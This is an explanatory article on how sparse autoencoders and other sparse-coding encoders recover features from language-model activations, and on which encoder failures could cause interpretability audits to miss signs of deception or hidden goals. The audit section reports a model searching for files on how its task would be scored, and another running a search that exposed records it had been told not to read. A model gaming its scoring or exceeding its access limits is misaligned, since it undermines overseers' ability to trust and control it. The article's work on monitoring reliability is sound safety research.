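# Greedy, convex and one-pass sparse inference: which feature encoders a safety audit can trust

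## What does a feature encoder do, and why does an audit depend on it?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, called an activation, that carries what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. Interpretability researchers study activations because a model's written output can leave out part of what produced it. Safety auditors have narrower questions about them, such as whether a model was representing deception while it gave a harmless-looking answer.

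A single number in an activation often has no clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's processing, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this code is unsafe". They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, that an activation extends further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present, and that features present together add up.

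The claim that features add together can be tested. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) summed an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the result was close to the activation for a picture of both. Summing the raw pixels gave no such match. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists counterexamples in which features interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces, and it treats the idea that each feature is a single direction as a useful approximation. Sparse encoders rely on that idea, so they may miss concepts that a model stores in another way.

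### More features than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap a little, which works as long as few features are active at once. They called this superposition and demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data, but it is still a hypothesis for large language models.

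Overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the rule correctly returns 1, 0 and 0. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, which is also the activation when no feature is active, so no method can distinguish the two cases.

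An intermediate case matters more for an audit. Suppose the first feature has strength 1 and the second 0.4. The dot products are then 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the same rule reports only the first feature. The activation still contains enough information to recover the second, because if strengths cannot be negative, 1 and 0.4 on the first two directions is the only combination of at most two features that produces this activation.

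### The equation and its unknowns

Write x for an activation and collect the feature directions, each scaled to length 1, as the columns of a matrix D. The matrix is the dictionary and each column is an atom. The standard model is then

x = Da + noise

where a is a vector with one coefficient per atom. Most of the coefficients are zero, which is why a is called a sparse code. The atoms with nonzero coefficients form the support, and k is the number of them. The noise term covers whatever the dictionary cannot express, including any part of the model's processing that does not take the form of directions.

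Bricken and colleagues worked with activations of 512 numbers and dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms, and analysed one of 4,096 atoms in detail. For that dictionary, finding a from x and D means solving 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and infinitely many codes fit. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, but searching for the sparsest code by brute force is infeasible, because even ten active atoms allow about 4 × 10²⁹ possible supports. The exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known fast method covers every case.

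An encoder is any procedure that takes x and returns a code, and the practical ones fall into three families.

Thresholding scores each atom once, typically by taking its dot product with the activation and adding an offset, and keeps the atoms that score high enough. It never revises a score based on which other atoms it kept.

Greedy methods pick the atom that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on the remainder. They stop after a set number of atoms or when the remainder is small. Orthogonal matching pursuit is the best-known example.

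Convex methods set all the coefficients together by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty drives most coefficients to exactly zero. The standard version is the LASSO.

Signal processing has theorems on when each family finds the true support, but those theorems start from a dictionary that somebody already knows.

### Two jobs in one network

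Nobody knows a language model's dictionary in advance, so researchers have to learn one from activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has an encoder, which multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds an offset and applies a thresholding rule to get a. It also has a decoder, which multiplies a by the dictionary D to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts together. In the original design it minimises

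‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

averaged over a large set of activations, with λ setting how hard the penalty pushes towards sparsity. Later designs changed the thresholding rule. A ReLU encoder keeps every positive score, a TopK encoder keeps the k highest, and a JumpReLU encoder learns a separate threshold for each atom. All of these are one-pass encoders and belong to the thresholding family.

The LASSO also minimises the formula above, but it solves for the best a on each activation separately. SAE training fits one fixed map that does well on average, which the SAE then applies to every activation without further optimisation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as giving up some precision for speed. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise notes in its definition of an SAE that the encoder's code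 can differ from the best sparse code for the same dictionary, because the encoder is a restricted procedure. The resulting loss in accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

An SAE learns its atoms once, from a large body of text, and then works out which of them are active on each input. These two steps are easy to separate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) froze an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a convex solver run on each input. When an audit misses a feature, either the dictionary has no good atom for it or the encoder left that atom at zero. A missing atom requires a new dictionary, but if the encoder is at fault, it may be enough to encode the same activations again with a slower method.

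Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic methods before settling on an SAE, which has a one-pass encoder, for two reasons. First, an SAE scales to very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activations). Second, they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and extract features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE encoder has about the same form as one of the model's own MLP layers, the feed-forward blocks that transform each token's activation, so it should have a similar ability to recover features.

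The first reason is solid. The second makes sense for a researcher who wants to explain how a model computes, since a feature the model cannot read explains nothing about its behaviour. It is weaker in an audit because Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model. In a large model, many later layers read the same activation, and together they may extract more than one thresholding step can. An audit could also start from MLP neurons instead of a learned dictionary, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's.

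### What an audit does with the code

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a working example. Its researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used an automated pipeline that built contrasting pairs of examples to identify features for a list of concepts chosen in advance, including deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by illegitimate means) and awareness of being evaluated. To monitor training, they sampled transcripts at intervals and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each one. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.

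One transcript was flagged because a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a filesystem for files about how its task would be scored. Many other flagged transcripts were harmless, because a deception feature can also fire when the model is reading about deception or writing a dishonest character into a story. A second pipeline, built on Claude, grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting groups, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

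An encoder can report a feature that is not present (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a miss). The transcript about a fictional liar is a different problem, since the deception feature may well be present there. Later stages of the pipeline can catch a false alarm, though this takes reviewers' time. They cannot catch a miss, because a transcript on which the relevant coefficient stayed at zero never reaches them. Relaxing the 99th-percentile rule would not help, because no later threshold can recover a coefficient that the encoder has set to zero.

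Auditors also draw conclusions from the absence of active features. In another episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but it ran too broad a search and saw the answer to its task. Anthropic observed that no concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, and took this to suggest an accident. The inference is reasonable, and features for cheating did become active once the answer had appeared, so the encoder could detect at least some relevant features in that transcript. But the inference is weaker the more often the encoder misses the features that would have shown intent.

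More ambitious goals also depend on the encoder. Elhage and colleagues wanted to list all of a model's features to support claims such as that the model will never deliberately deceive. They granted that finding a deception feature would prove little, since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too. An auditor needs to know when the feature is active and what it then affects, and has to rely on the encoder to tell when it is active.

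Developers often judge SAEs by how well they rebuild activations at a given level of sparsity, but this measure barely changes when an encoder misses a rare feature that an auditor needs to find. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 100,000, with a coefficient of 10, and its atom overlaps no other active atom. An encoder that always misses it adds 10² ÷ 100,000 = 0.001 to the average squared error. Reading the coefficient 0.1 too low on a feature present on one token in ten adds the same amount, 0.1² ÷ 10 = 0.001. The measure counts these errors equally, although the second hardly matters to an auditor and the first could hide all the evidence the audit needs.

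### Rare is not the same as weak

The features that encoders miss can be small in two unrelated senses. They can be rare, meaning active on a very small share of inputs, or weak, meaning that their coefficients are small compared with those of the other features active on the same input.

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied is rare but strong. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, yet where the feature's coefficient rose above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script. Such a feature is fairly easy to detect once the dictionary has an atom for it. But training may fail to produce that atom, because a rare feature appears in few examples and representing it reduces the average error only slightly. Some features are far rarer. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with a modest public presence, such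 as several of the paper's own authors, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

Even this well-behaved feature missed some Arabic script. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", but a different Arabic-script feature fired on each of them. The full code therefore still represented the script, while an auditor monitoring only the first feature would have recorded five misses. The feature also fired on tokens that were not in Arabic script, especially when it was only weakly active. Just 25% of tokens were in Arabic script when it was barely active, compared with 81% of all tokens on which it was active. If a monitor had flagged every token with any activity, about one in five of its alerts would have been wrong.

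The opposite case is a feature that is common but weak, such as one for formal tone that is active on half of all tokens at a strength of 0.4, alongside topic features at a strength of 1. The training text contains many examples of it, so the dictionary can learn its atom well. But on an individual token, interference from a stronger feature can push its score below the threshold, as happened to the feature of strength 0.4 in the plane. More training text would help little, but an encoder that accounts for the strong feature before testing for the weak one might recover it.

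A feature tied to a hidden goal could well be both rare and weak. It might be active in only a handful of conversations, and weaker there than the features for the model's current task. To find it, an auditor would need a dictionary that had learned its atom from very few examples, and an encoder that could detect that atom despite interference from the stronger features.

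## When do the theorems guarantee that the right features are found?

Before asking whether an encoder found the right features, an auditor needs to know that only one sparse code could have produced the activation. We assume for now that the auditor knows the dictionary and that there is no noise.

Suppose that two different codes, a and b, each have at most k active features and both produce the activation x. Then Da = Db, so D(a − b) = 0. Since a − b has at most 2k nonzero entries, some group of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent, which means that the atoms sum to zero under some weights that are not all zero. If the dictionary contains no such group, x has only one code with k or fewer active features. The condition is also necessary, because if 2k atoms do sum to zero in this way, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the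 same activation.

The number of atoms in the smallest dependent group is the dictionary's spark, so the condition is a spark above 2k. The three directions in a plane from the earlier example have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three add up to zero, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for k = 1. For k = 2, the activation with strengths 1 and 0.4 on the first two directions, for instance, also equals 0.6 times the first direction minus 0.4 times the third. Forbidding negative strengths rules out this second solution. SAE encoders normally return no negative strengths, so the conditions in theorems that allow both signs, as most of those below do, can be stricter than these encoders need.

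In d dimensions any d + 1 vectors are dependent, so the uniqueness condition cannot hold for k above d/2. Directions drawn at random reach that limit with probability one. In 768 dimensions the limit is 384 active features. A unique code can still be hard to find, and if some atoms are nearly dependent, a little noise can make a wrong code fit as well as the right one.

The restricted isometry property rules out near-dependence. A dictionary has this property, at order k and with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if

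(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every code a with at most k nonzero entries. Small groups of atoms then behave almost as if they were at right angles. The lower half of the inequality is enough for uniqueness. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two k-sparse codes produce activations a distance e apart, the codes themselves are then at most e/γ apart. With γ = 0.1, noise of size 0.05 could hide a difference of 0.5 between two codes, which is enough to lose a feature of strength 0.4.

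A strong enough version of the property also solves the search problem. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a 2008 theorem by Emmanuel Candès, by which convex minimisation recovers every k-sparse code stably if δ at order 2k is below √2 − 1, about 0.41. Stable recovery means that a little noise causes only a small error. But an auditor cannot check this condition for a learned dictionary, because certifying the restricted isometry property of a given matrix is NP-hard (Mendoza-Smith, 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*).

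### Coherence, a bound that an auditor can check

Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Computing it takes one dot product per pair of atoms, and it gives a guarantee for a greedy and a convex method at once. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

then, without noise, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and basis pursuit both recover every k-sparse code exactly. Basis pursuit is the noise-free form of the LASSO. Among all codes with Da = x, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved the result for basis pursuit in 2003, and Joel Tropp proved it for OMP in *Greed Is Good* (2004).

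To prove the result for OMP, let M be the largest absolute strength among the k active features. The atom with that strength has a dot product with the activation of at least M − (k − 1)μM in absolute value, because each of the other k − 1 features can reduce it by at most μM. An inactive atom's dot product is at most kμM in absolute value. OMP therefore picks an active atom first whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the bound above. It then fits the chosen atoms to the activation and subtracts the best fit. The remainder is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again at each step, and OMP finds the whole support in k steps.

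For basis pursuit, let h be any nonzero vector with Dh = 0, so that adding h to the true code leaves the activation unchanged. Taking the dot product of Dh with atom i shows that |hᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other entries' absolute values. Each |hᵢ| is therefore at most μ/(1 + μ) of the sum of all the absolute values, and under the bound any k of them make up less than half of that sum. Adding h to the true code therefore adds more outside the support than it can cancel inside, so the true code has the smallest sum of absolute values.

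Without noise, the guarantees for greedy and convex methods don't depend on how strong each feature is, so they cover a feature of strength 0.01 beside one of strength 10. Real activations contain noise, which limits how weak a feature either method can detect. Even without noise, the guarantee for one-pass encoders also depends on how much stronger the strongest feature is than the weakest.

Realistic dictionaries have far more active features than the bound allows. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark of synthetic activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Each feature's largest cosine with any other averages about 0.15. Coherence is the largest cosine over all pairs, so it is at least 0.15, and the bound is at most (1 + 6.7)/2 = 3.8, which covers at most 3 active features. If the directions are independent and random, the largest cosine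 among all 134 million pairs should be about 0.21, and the bound covers only 2.

Better-spaced directions would help less than one might hope. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that N unit vectors in d dimensions can have:

μ ≥ √((N − d)/(d(N − 1)))

For the benchmark's size, the Welch bound is about 0.035. If the dictionary's coherence were that low, the coherence guarantee would cover 14 active features. When atoms greatly outnumber dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√d, so the guarantee covers at most about √d/2 active features, however the directions are arranged. Covering 34 active features with 16,384 atoms would take at least 3,500 dimensions.

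*SynthSAEBench* estimates that its benchmark has about as much interference as a billion random features would cause in 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of the small open model Gemma-2-2b. That is much more than trillions of random features would cause at the width of a modern large model, so the benchmark is a harsh case for the widest models. But even if the coherence were halved to 0.075, the theorems would cover only 7 features instead of 3.

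Mendoza-Smith designs a dictionary with a guarantee in mind. Each atom uses only a few coordinates of the activation, at positions drawn at random before training. With suitable parameters, any small group of atoms touches many different coordinates, which limits how far the atoms can cancel one another. He proves that codes are unique if the atoms also spread their weight evenly over their coordinates, and that OMP finds the support under a stricter condition. On the open model Qwen2.5-3B, a version with seven coordinates per atom stored 293 times fewer decoder values than an ordinary SAE and kept 84% of the SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions. But he presents the theorems as motivation for the design and does not claim that they certify his experiments. Even if the theorems applied, a code would be unique only for the constrained dictionary, whose atoms may not be the model's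 own features.

### Typical codes and the phase transition

The coherence bound assumes that every active feature interferes by the largest possible amount and that all the interference has the same sign. Random directions rarely behave like that. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768 = 0.036, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. If 34 features are active at strength 1, the magnitude of their combined interference on another atom is typically about √34 × 0.036 = 0.21. In the worst case, with 34 overlaps of 0.15 that all have the same sign, it would be 5.1.

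Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, turned this observation into theorems in the mid-2000s. For convex minimisation to recover every k-sparse code, a random dictionary needs about k log(N/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor. With a constant of one and natural logarithms, the benchmark's 34 active features would need about 210 dimensions, and the benchmark has 768. A guarantee based on coherence would need on the order of k² log N dimensions for the same dictionary, because it bounds every overlap by the largest one.

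Donoho and Jared Tanner then worked out where recovery begins to fail in typical cases. They described each problem by two ratios, d/N and k/d, and found a curve dividing the possible pairs. For a large random dictionary, basis pursuit recovers nearly every k-sparse code on one side of the curve and almost none well beyond it. The change becomes more abrupt as the dimensions grow, so they call it a phase transition.

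The codes whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the dictionary projects this solid into d dimensions. Basis pursuit recovers a code if the face containing it stays on the surface after the projection. If the face ends up in the interior, some other code with a smaller sum gives the same activation, so basis pursuit fails. Donoho and Tanner calculated the share of faces that stay on the surface.

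The table compares these limits for the synthetic benchmark and for the main experiment in Mendoza-Smith. The SAEs in that experiment keep 64 features per token on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M. The phase-transition rows give the results of Donoho and Tanner's formula for random dictionaries of the same size.

| | *SynthSAEBench* | Mendoza-Smith, Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 4,096 in 512 |
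| Active or selected features | about 34 | 64 |
| Coherence guarantee at the Welch bound | 14 | 12 |
| Phase transition, either sign | about 115 | about 105 |
| Phase transition, no negative strengths | about 140 | about 135 |
| Uniqueness for random directions | 384 | 256 |

Typical codes are recoverable at both sizes by a wide margin, even though both sizes are well outside the guarantee that an auditor can check. So a failed coherence test is not evidence that an encoder is getting features wrong.

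The phase transition gives an audit less assurance than the table suggests. It describes recovery of nearly every support chosen independently of the dictionary, so some supports can still fail. Guaranteeing recovery of every support requires a threshold several times lower. The failures may also be spread unevenly across features. If the atom for deception is close to the atom for a common, strong feature, recovery could fail whenever the two appear together, even while the average over all features looks excellent.

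### Reading features with a single linear map

Basis pursuit and OMP are nonlinear procedures that take several steps. A one-pass encoder scores every atom with one linear map, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out the consequences of this restriction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. A model represents features linearly if x = Da. Its features are linearly accessible if there is also a matrix B such that every entry of Bᵀx is within ε of the true strength, for every k-sparse code with strengths between −1 and 1.

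Their main theorem says that linear accessibility requires on the order of

(k²/log k) · log(N/k)

dimensions, and that about k² log N are enough. Nonlinear recovery needs about k log(N/k). For a million features with 100 active, and with all constants set to one, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear readout about 20,000. The true constants could shift both numbers considerably, but the gap between them widens as more features become active.

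A space of k² log N dimensions suffices because random directions in it have low coherence. Their overlaps are below ε/k, so k active features together disturb any readout by less than ε. The lower bound is harder to prove because B can differ from D. The product BᵀD has one row and one column per feature, but its rank cannot exceed d. It must also be close to the identity matrix, and a large matrix close to the identity must have high rank. Garg and colleagues show that when d is too small, some feature's readout must pick up interference of more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these disturbances have the same sign, so a code in which only k such features are active shifts the readout by more than ε.

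Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for the easier task of deciding whether each feature is present by comparing its score with any fixed threshold for that feature. The bound therefore also applies to encoders that add an offset and a ReLU, and to JumpReLU encoders. TopK encoders compare scores with one another, so the theorem does not apply to them as stated, although interference distorts their scores in the same way.

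Their construction also shows that two atoms can point in almost the same direction and still be perfectly readable, provided that the vector used to read each feature is at right angles to the other feature's atom. An SAE's encoder vector for a feature may therefore differ from its decoder atom for good reason, and high coherence between decoder atoms does not by itself make features unreadable. Reading such close atoms requires longer vectors. If all the reading vectors and atoms have length close to 1, each feature's reading vector nearly coincides with its atom, and the atoms of different features must be almost at right angles.

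The k² cost is a worst-case result as well, and Vompa derives the typical-case counterpart. Choose any support of k features, draw the atoms at random and read each feature with a plain dot product. Without noise, every readout is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − p if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2N/p)

The number of dimensions required now grows with k instead of k², but the factor in front is large. For the synthetic benchmark's 34 active features, with ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 4,100 dimensions.

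This formula is conservative, so a direct estimate for the benchmark's 768 dimensions is useful. Suppose that all 34 active features have strength 1 and the atoms are random. The interference on each inactive atom then has a typical size of 0.21. About 140 of the 16,350 inactive atoms would exceed a threshold of 0.5, or about four false alarms for every active feature. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reduce the false alarms to about one per activation, but about six of the 34 active features would then fall below it. On the same noise-free activations, basis pursuit should make almost no errors, since 34 is far below its limit of about 115. A sparse code can therefore be easy to recover in several steps even when no single threshold on dot products separates active from inactive atoms.

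Language models may not store features that densely. Bricken and colleagues' argument for a one-pass encoder suggests that they do not, at least for features that the next layer has to read in one step. But Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery over several layers, and concludes that language models could hold features too densely packed for an SAE's encoder to read. Whether trained models carry out such recovery is still an open question, and the value of slower encoders to an audit depends on the answer.

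### Are activations sparse mixtures of features?

Every theorem so far assumes that x = Da with a sparse a. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training would produce such activations. They consider an idealised classifier whose labels depend on hidden variables through a linear map. At most k of the variables are nonzero at once, and the map has a spark above 2k. They prove that if the network's activation has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part used for classification is linear in the variables and inherits the spark condition, so each activation still has a unique sparse code. With fewer dimensions, the best encoding is generally nonlinear. In their experiment, the labels depended on eight dimensions. Networks restricted to linear encodings did worse than nonlinear ones when the activation had fewer than eight dimensions, and the gap closed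 at eight.

A language model is also a classifier, since it picks the next token from a fixed vocabulary. But nobody can count the hidden variables behind human text, so we cannot tell from the theorem which case applies.

Peng and colleagues test the assumption through its consequences. They first consider a sufficiently rich set of activations that comes from a dictionary whose small groups of atoms are far from linearly dependent. They prove that any smaller dictionary describing these activations exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They then show that, with a suitable sparsity setting, an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should still learn the most common ones. Larger SAEs should therefore keep most of the features found by smaller ones.

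To check this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs of around 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger SAE. Across five different sets of training text, pairs of SAEs shared 26 to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparse codes, most pairs shared none and no pair shared more than 15%. This is good evidence that SAEs find something stable in these models, but less direct evidence about the token-by-token activations that an auditor would inspect. The theory also predicts that an SAE learns the least common atoms last.

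Correlated features cause a different problem, because placing them close together can help a network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. The directions for related words formed clusters and those for the months formed a circle, rather than spreading out as evenly as possible. This happened especially when the autoencoder had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The overlap helped the autoencoder use "December" to reconstruct "Christmas", because the two words tend to appear together.

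In the cleanest case studied by Prieto and colleagues, a feature's readout is its own strength multiplied by the squared length of its direction, which is less than 1, plus interference from correlated features. When those correlated features are absent, the readout is weaker. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a model has to handle without the usual help. In an audit, a feature may be harder to detect exactly where it is out of place, such as a concealment feature active during a routine coding task. Clustering also raises coherence above what random directions would give, so the phase transition in the table may be too optimistic for features inside a cluster.

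### The dispute over superposition

Some researchers now doubt that networks rely on superposition as much as the field assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find that evidence in InceptionV1, an early image model. In a well-known example, a car feature appeared to be spread over unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

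Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on the threshold for counting weak activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects when judged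 by the texts that activate it, but its output is the same in both cases.

These findings bear mainly on MLP neurons, but auditors often apply SAEs to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Crowding is harder to avoid there because a model has far more neurons across its layers than the residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap even if every neuron is clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would add too much noise.

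If neurons are the right units, an auditor can record their values directly, and the limits on recovering a sparse code don't apply. The auditor must still interpret a large number of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

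An auditor also could not treat neuron outputs as atoms and recover them from the residual stream, because hundreds of thousands of atoms would be active, far above the limit of d/2 in a stream of a few thousand dimensions. An SAE uses far fewer active atoms, so it has to combine many neurons' contributions in each atom or leave some of them out.

Like average reconstruction error, the 2.9% figure hardly changes when a rare feature is lost, so the test cannot show whether the discarded activations contained one. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions of neurons are most precise for strong activations, but a weak sign of a hidden goal could be among the activations they removed.

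## What do one-pass encoders miss?

A one-pass encoder first gives each atom i the score

sᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

where the reading vector wᵢ is one row of the encoder matrix and bᵢ is a learned bias. Some SAEs subtract an offset from x first, which has the same effect as changing the biases. The common designs differ in how they threshold the scores.

| Encoder | Coefficient for atom i | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
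| ReLU | max(sᵢ, 0) | the bias bᵢ acts as one |
| TopK | sᵢ if it is among the k highest scores for this activation, otherwise 0 | changes with every activation |
| BatchTopK, during training | sᵢ if it is among the nk highest scores in a batch of n activations, otherwise 0 | changes with every batch |
| BatchTopK, after training | sᵢ if sᵢ > θ, otherwise 0 | one fixed θ for all atoms |
| JumpReLU | sᵢ if sᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0 | a learned θᵢ for each atom |

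The ReLU rule fits the pattern if we write the bias as −β. An atom is then active when wᵢ · x exceeds β, and its coefficient is wᵢ · x − β. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (Papyan, Romano and Elad, 2016) points out that this is exactly the operation known in signal processing as soft thresholding with non-negative coefficients. JumpReLU is a form of hard thresholding, which leaves the scores it keeps unchanged.

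TopK fixes the number of active atoms for each activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to train an SAE with 16 million atoms on GPT-4's activations. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets this number vary between activations in a batch. Because this makes an activation's code depend on the rest of the batch, a fixed threshold replaces the rule after training. The threshold is the smallest score kept in each batch, averaged over several batches. This turns BatchTopK into a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all atoms. More recent work such as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same switch.

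### How a strong feature hides a weak one

Suppose that each reading vector equals its atom, which is how Gao and colleagues start training, and that the biases are zero. Substituting x = Da + noise into the score gives

sᵢ = aᵢ + (sum over the other active atoms j of aⱼ × the cosine between atoms i and j) + noise

The score is the true coefficient plus interference from every other active atom. A small example, which we call activation A, shows how much damage this can do. It has three atoms in three dimensions:

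atom 1 = (1, 0, 0), atom 2 = (0, 1, 0), atom 3 = (0.3, 0, 0.954)

Atom 1 is active at strength 10 and atom 2 at strength 1, so x = (10, 1, 0). The scores are 10, 1 and 3. Atom 3 is absent, but it scores three times as high as atom 2 because it overlaps the strong atom 1. A TopK encoder with k = 2 therefore selects atoms 1 and 3, missing atom 2 and falsely detecting atom 3, even though k is correct. No shared threshold selects exactly atoms 1 and 2 either. A threshold below 1 selects all three atoms, one between 1 and 3 selects atoms 1 and 3, and one between 3 and 10 selects only atom 1.

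The activation itself is not to blame. The coherence here is 0.3, so the bound for OMP and basis pursuit is (1 + 1/0.3)/2 = 2.17, and both are certain to recover two active features. Thresholding has a stricter bound:

k < ½ (1 + (1/μ) · |a_min|/|a_max|)

where a_min and a_max are the weakest and strongest active coefficients. For activation A the right-hand side is 0.67, so the guarantee does not apply.

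*Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II* derives the ratio by comparing the scores of active and inactive atoms. Thresholding is guaranteed to work if the interference on every atom stays below half the smallest active coefficient, because every active atom then outscores every inactive one. The ratio appears because the interference grows with the strongest features, while the margin depends on the weakest. In the worst case, an active atom scores only |a_min| − (k − 1)μ|a_max| and an inactive one scores kμ|a_max|. The bound follows from requiring the first score to exceed the second. OMP avoids the ratio because it only has to identify the strongest remaining feature at each step.

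The bound requires the weakest active feature to be more than (2k − 1)μ times as strong as the strongest. At a coherence of 0.15, the lowest value the synthetic benchmark could have, the weaker of two active features must be more than 45% as strong as the other. With three active features, the weakest must be more than 75% as strong as the strongest, and with four, no code can satisfy the bound. Papyan and colleagues also prove a version with noise, which lowers the limit on k further.

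The guarantee still depends on the ratio |a_min|/|a_max| when the threshold adapts to the activation. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) proves a guarantee for keeping the k largest scores under nearly the same condition, kμ ≤ |a_min|/(2|a_max|). TopK changes only where the ranking is cut, so it cannot fix the wrong ranking in activation A.

### Does the ratio matter for typical activations?

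These bounds assume the worst possible interference. Papyan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the ratio may matter less in practice, but an earlier result gives reason to doubt that. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008) analysed what they call the maximum correlation estimator on random dictionaries, where interference mostly cancels. This estimator takes the dot product of the activation with every atom and keeps the k largest in absolute value. Apart from the absolute value, it is a TopK encoder whose reading vectors equal its atoms.

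They measure weakness by the minimum-to-average ratio (MAR), which is the square of the smallest active coefficient divided by the average square of all the active ones. When noise is low, the estimator finds the whole support with probability approaching one if the number of dimensions exceeds

(8/MAR) · k log(N − k)

Under the same conditions, the LASSO needs about 2k log(N − k) + k + 1 dimensions, regardless of MAR.

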